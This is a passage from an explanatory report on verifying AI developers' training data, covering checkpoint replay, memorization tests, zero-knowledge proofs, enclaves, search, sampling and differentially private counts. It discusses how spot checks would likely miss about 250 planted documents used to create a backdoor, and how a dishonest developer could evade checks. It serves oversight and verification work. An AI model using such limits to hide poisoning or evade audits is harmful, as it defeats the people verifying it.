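- **Compare totals.** The training records should show how many tokens the model processed. If the records show 15 trillion but the files contain 12 trillion, the developer needs to explain the difference. Repeated use of some documents might account for it.
- **Follow the money.** If the developer paid to license an archive, the evaluator can look for that archive in the dataset or for a record of why the developer left it out.
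- **Test the model's memory.** If the model can recite a long, unusual passage without using a search tool, the passage should be in the data. If it isn't, part of the data is probably missing.

These checks can expose a careless omission, but a dishonest developer could prepare for most of them. For stronger assurance, the evaluator needs evidence that ties the data to the finished weights.

### Proofs of training data

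Building a program from its source code may take minutes or hours, but repeating the training of a leading model could take weeks and cost a great deal of money. Even an honest repeat might not produce identical weights, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed checking parts of the training instead. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. It also publishes hashes that commit it to those checkpoints and to the data and code it used. A verifier can then choose an interval, repeat the training from the checkpoint at its start and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

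Another check relies on models temporarily memorizing the text they were just trained on. A checkpoint should predict the most recent training text unusually well. If it predicts that text no better than similar text it was never trained on, the developer may not have used the data it listed. In experiments with small language models such as GPT-2, the checks caught a wide range of false records, including every attack known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained.

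For a leading model, even a partial check would be a big project. If a training run took 29 days on 100,000 chips, a government with 1,000 of the same chips would need 29 days to repeat 1% of it. The verifier would have to do this work inside the sandbox, because it requires the data, the code and the checkpoints.

Spot checks are also likely to miss small additions. If a developer divided its training into 1,000 intervals and used undisclosed data in only one, a verifier that repeated ten at random would have a 1% chance of choosing the right one. Even if it did, the effect of a few documents might be too small to distinguish from rounding errors. The memory test does not solve this because it can check only documents that the developer has listed. About 250 planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so these methods offer more assurance about the bulk of the data than about deliberate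 poisoning.

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that particular data produced particular weights without revealing either. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues report that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps.

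Training inside enclaves looks more practical. An enclave could hash each batch of data as it arrived and sign a record linking the hashes to the final weights. A developer might accept the slowdown from running in confidential mode. But training a leading model takes thousands of servers, and the developer usually controls the building that houses them, so it could attack the hardware.

All these methods rely on records made during training, so they are of little use for a model whose developer kept none. A government could start by requiring developers to hash their datasets and keep regular checkpoints. Hashing takes little compute compared with training and reveals nothing useful about the data. It would let an evaluator detect whether the developer edited the files after being asked for them, but it would not prove that the developer used the dataset.

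### Searching, sampling, counting and reading

Once the evaluator has reason to trust the dataset, its size largely determines how to examine it.

| Method | Size it can handle | What it exposes | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Hundreds of terabytes | The number of matches, and the search terms to anyone who reviews the program | Anything the search terms do not describe |
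| Random sampling | Any size | The full text of each document in the sample | Rare documents |
| Counting with added noise | Anything a program can search | Approximate totals, including how the developer mixed its sources | Small counts |
| Full reading | Selected code and a few thousand documents | Everything the reader sees | Little, if the reader has enough time and skill |

Searching is the only practical way to look for rare documents in a very large dataset. If each machine can scan one gigabyte a second, 100 machines would get through 300 terabytes in 50 minutes. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than a million years to read the same data. Searching by meaning takes much more computation than searching for words, so the evaluator may want to use it only on sources likely to cover the subject.

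Sampling works well for common features, such as the share of documents that contain someone's home address. If 3,000 random documents contain no home addresses, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all documents contain one. But in a dataset of 10 billion documents, that could still be nearly 10 million documents. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of 250 planted documents in the same dataset, the evaluator would need to sample about 120 million.

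Adding noise to counts mainly protects the people whose information is in the data. The strictest version is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the answer. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible answers *S*, the method must satisfy:

Pr[answer to *D* is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[answer to *D′* is in *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and less accuracy. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most about 11%, and a simple count is typically off by about ten. The ε values of separate answers add up, so ten such answers could have a total ε of 1. The sandbox can set its query limit by capping that total.

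Noise does little to protect the developer's methods. A competitor can learn something useful from a noisy count showing that about 40% of the training text is computer code, even if the exact figure is 39.8%. To protect the methods, the sandbox can instead report the answer to a narrower question, such as whether the data contains more than 100 documents about a particular pathogen.

Reading everything is more practical for code than for data, but even code can be too long to read in full. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read 100,000 lines. Huawei's reviewers used automated tools to scan whole products, because the company's software was too large and complicated to analyse without them. An AI evaluator could use similar tools to find the code that selects data, trains refusals and applies filters, and then have people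 read those parts closely.

The evaluator will need more than one method for most questions about data. To check for dangerous biology, it could search the whole dataset, take a random sample of the matches and have a cleared biologist read them on a screen at the site. If the search returned 10,000 matches and 60 of the 200 sampled were dangerous, the evaluator could report an estimate of about 3,000 dangerous documents without removing any from the site. It should also report the search's recall on known documents, because if the search found only 57% of them, the true number would be closer to 5,300.
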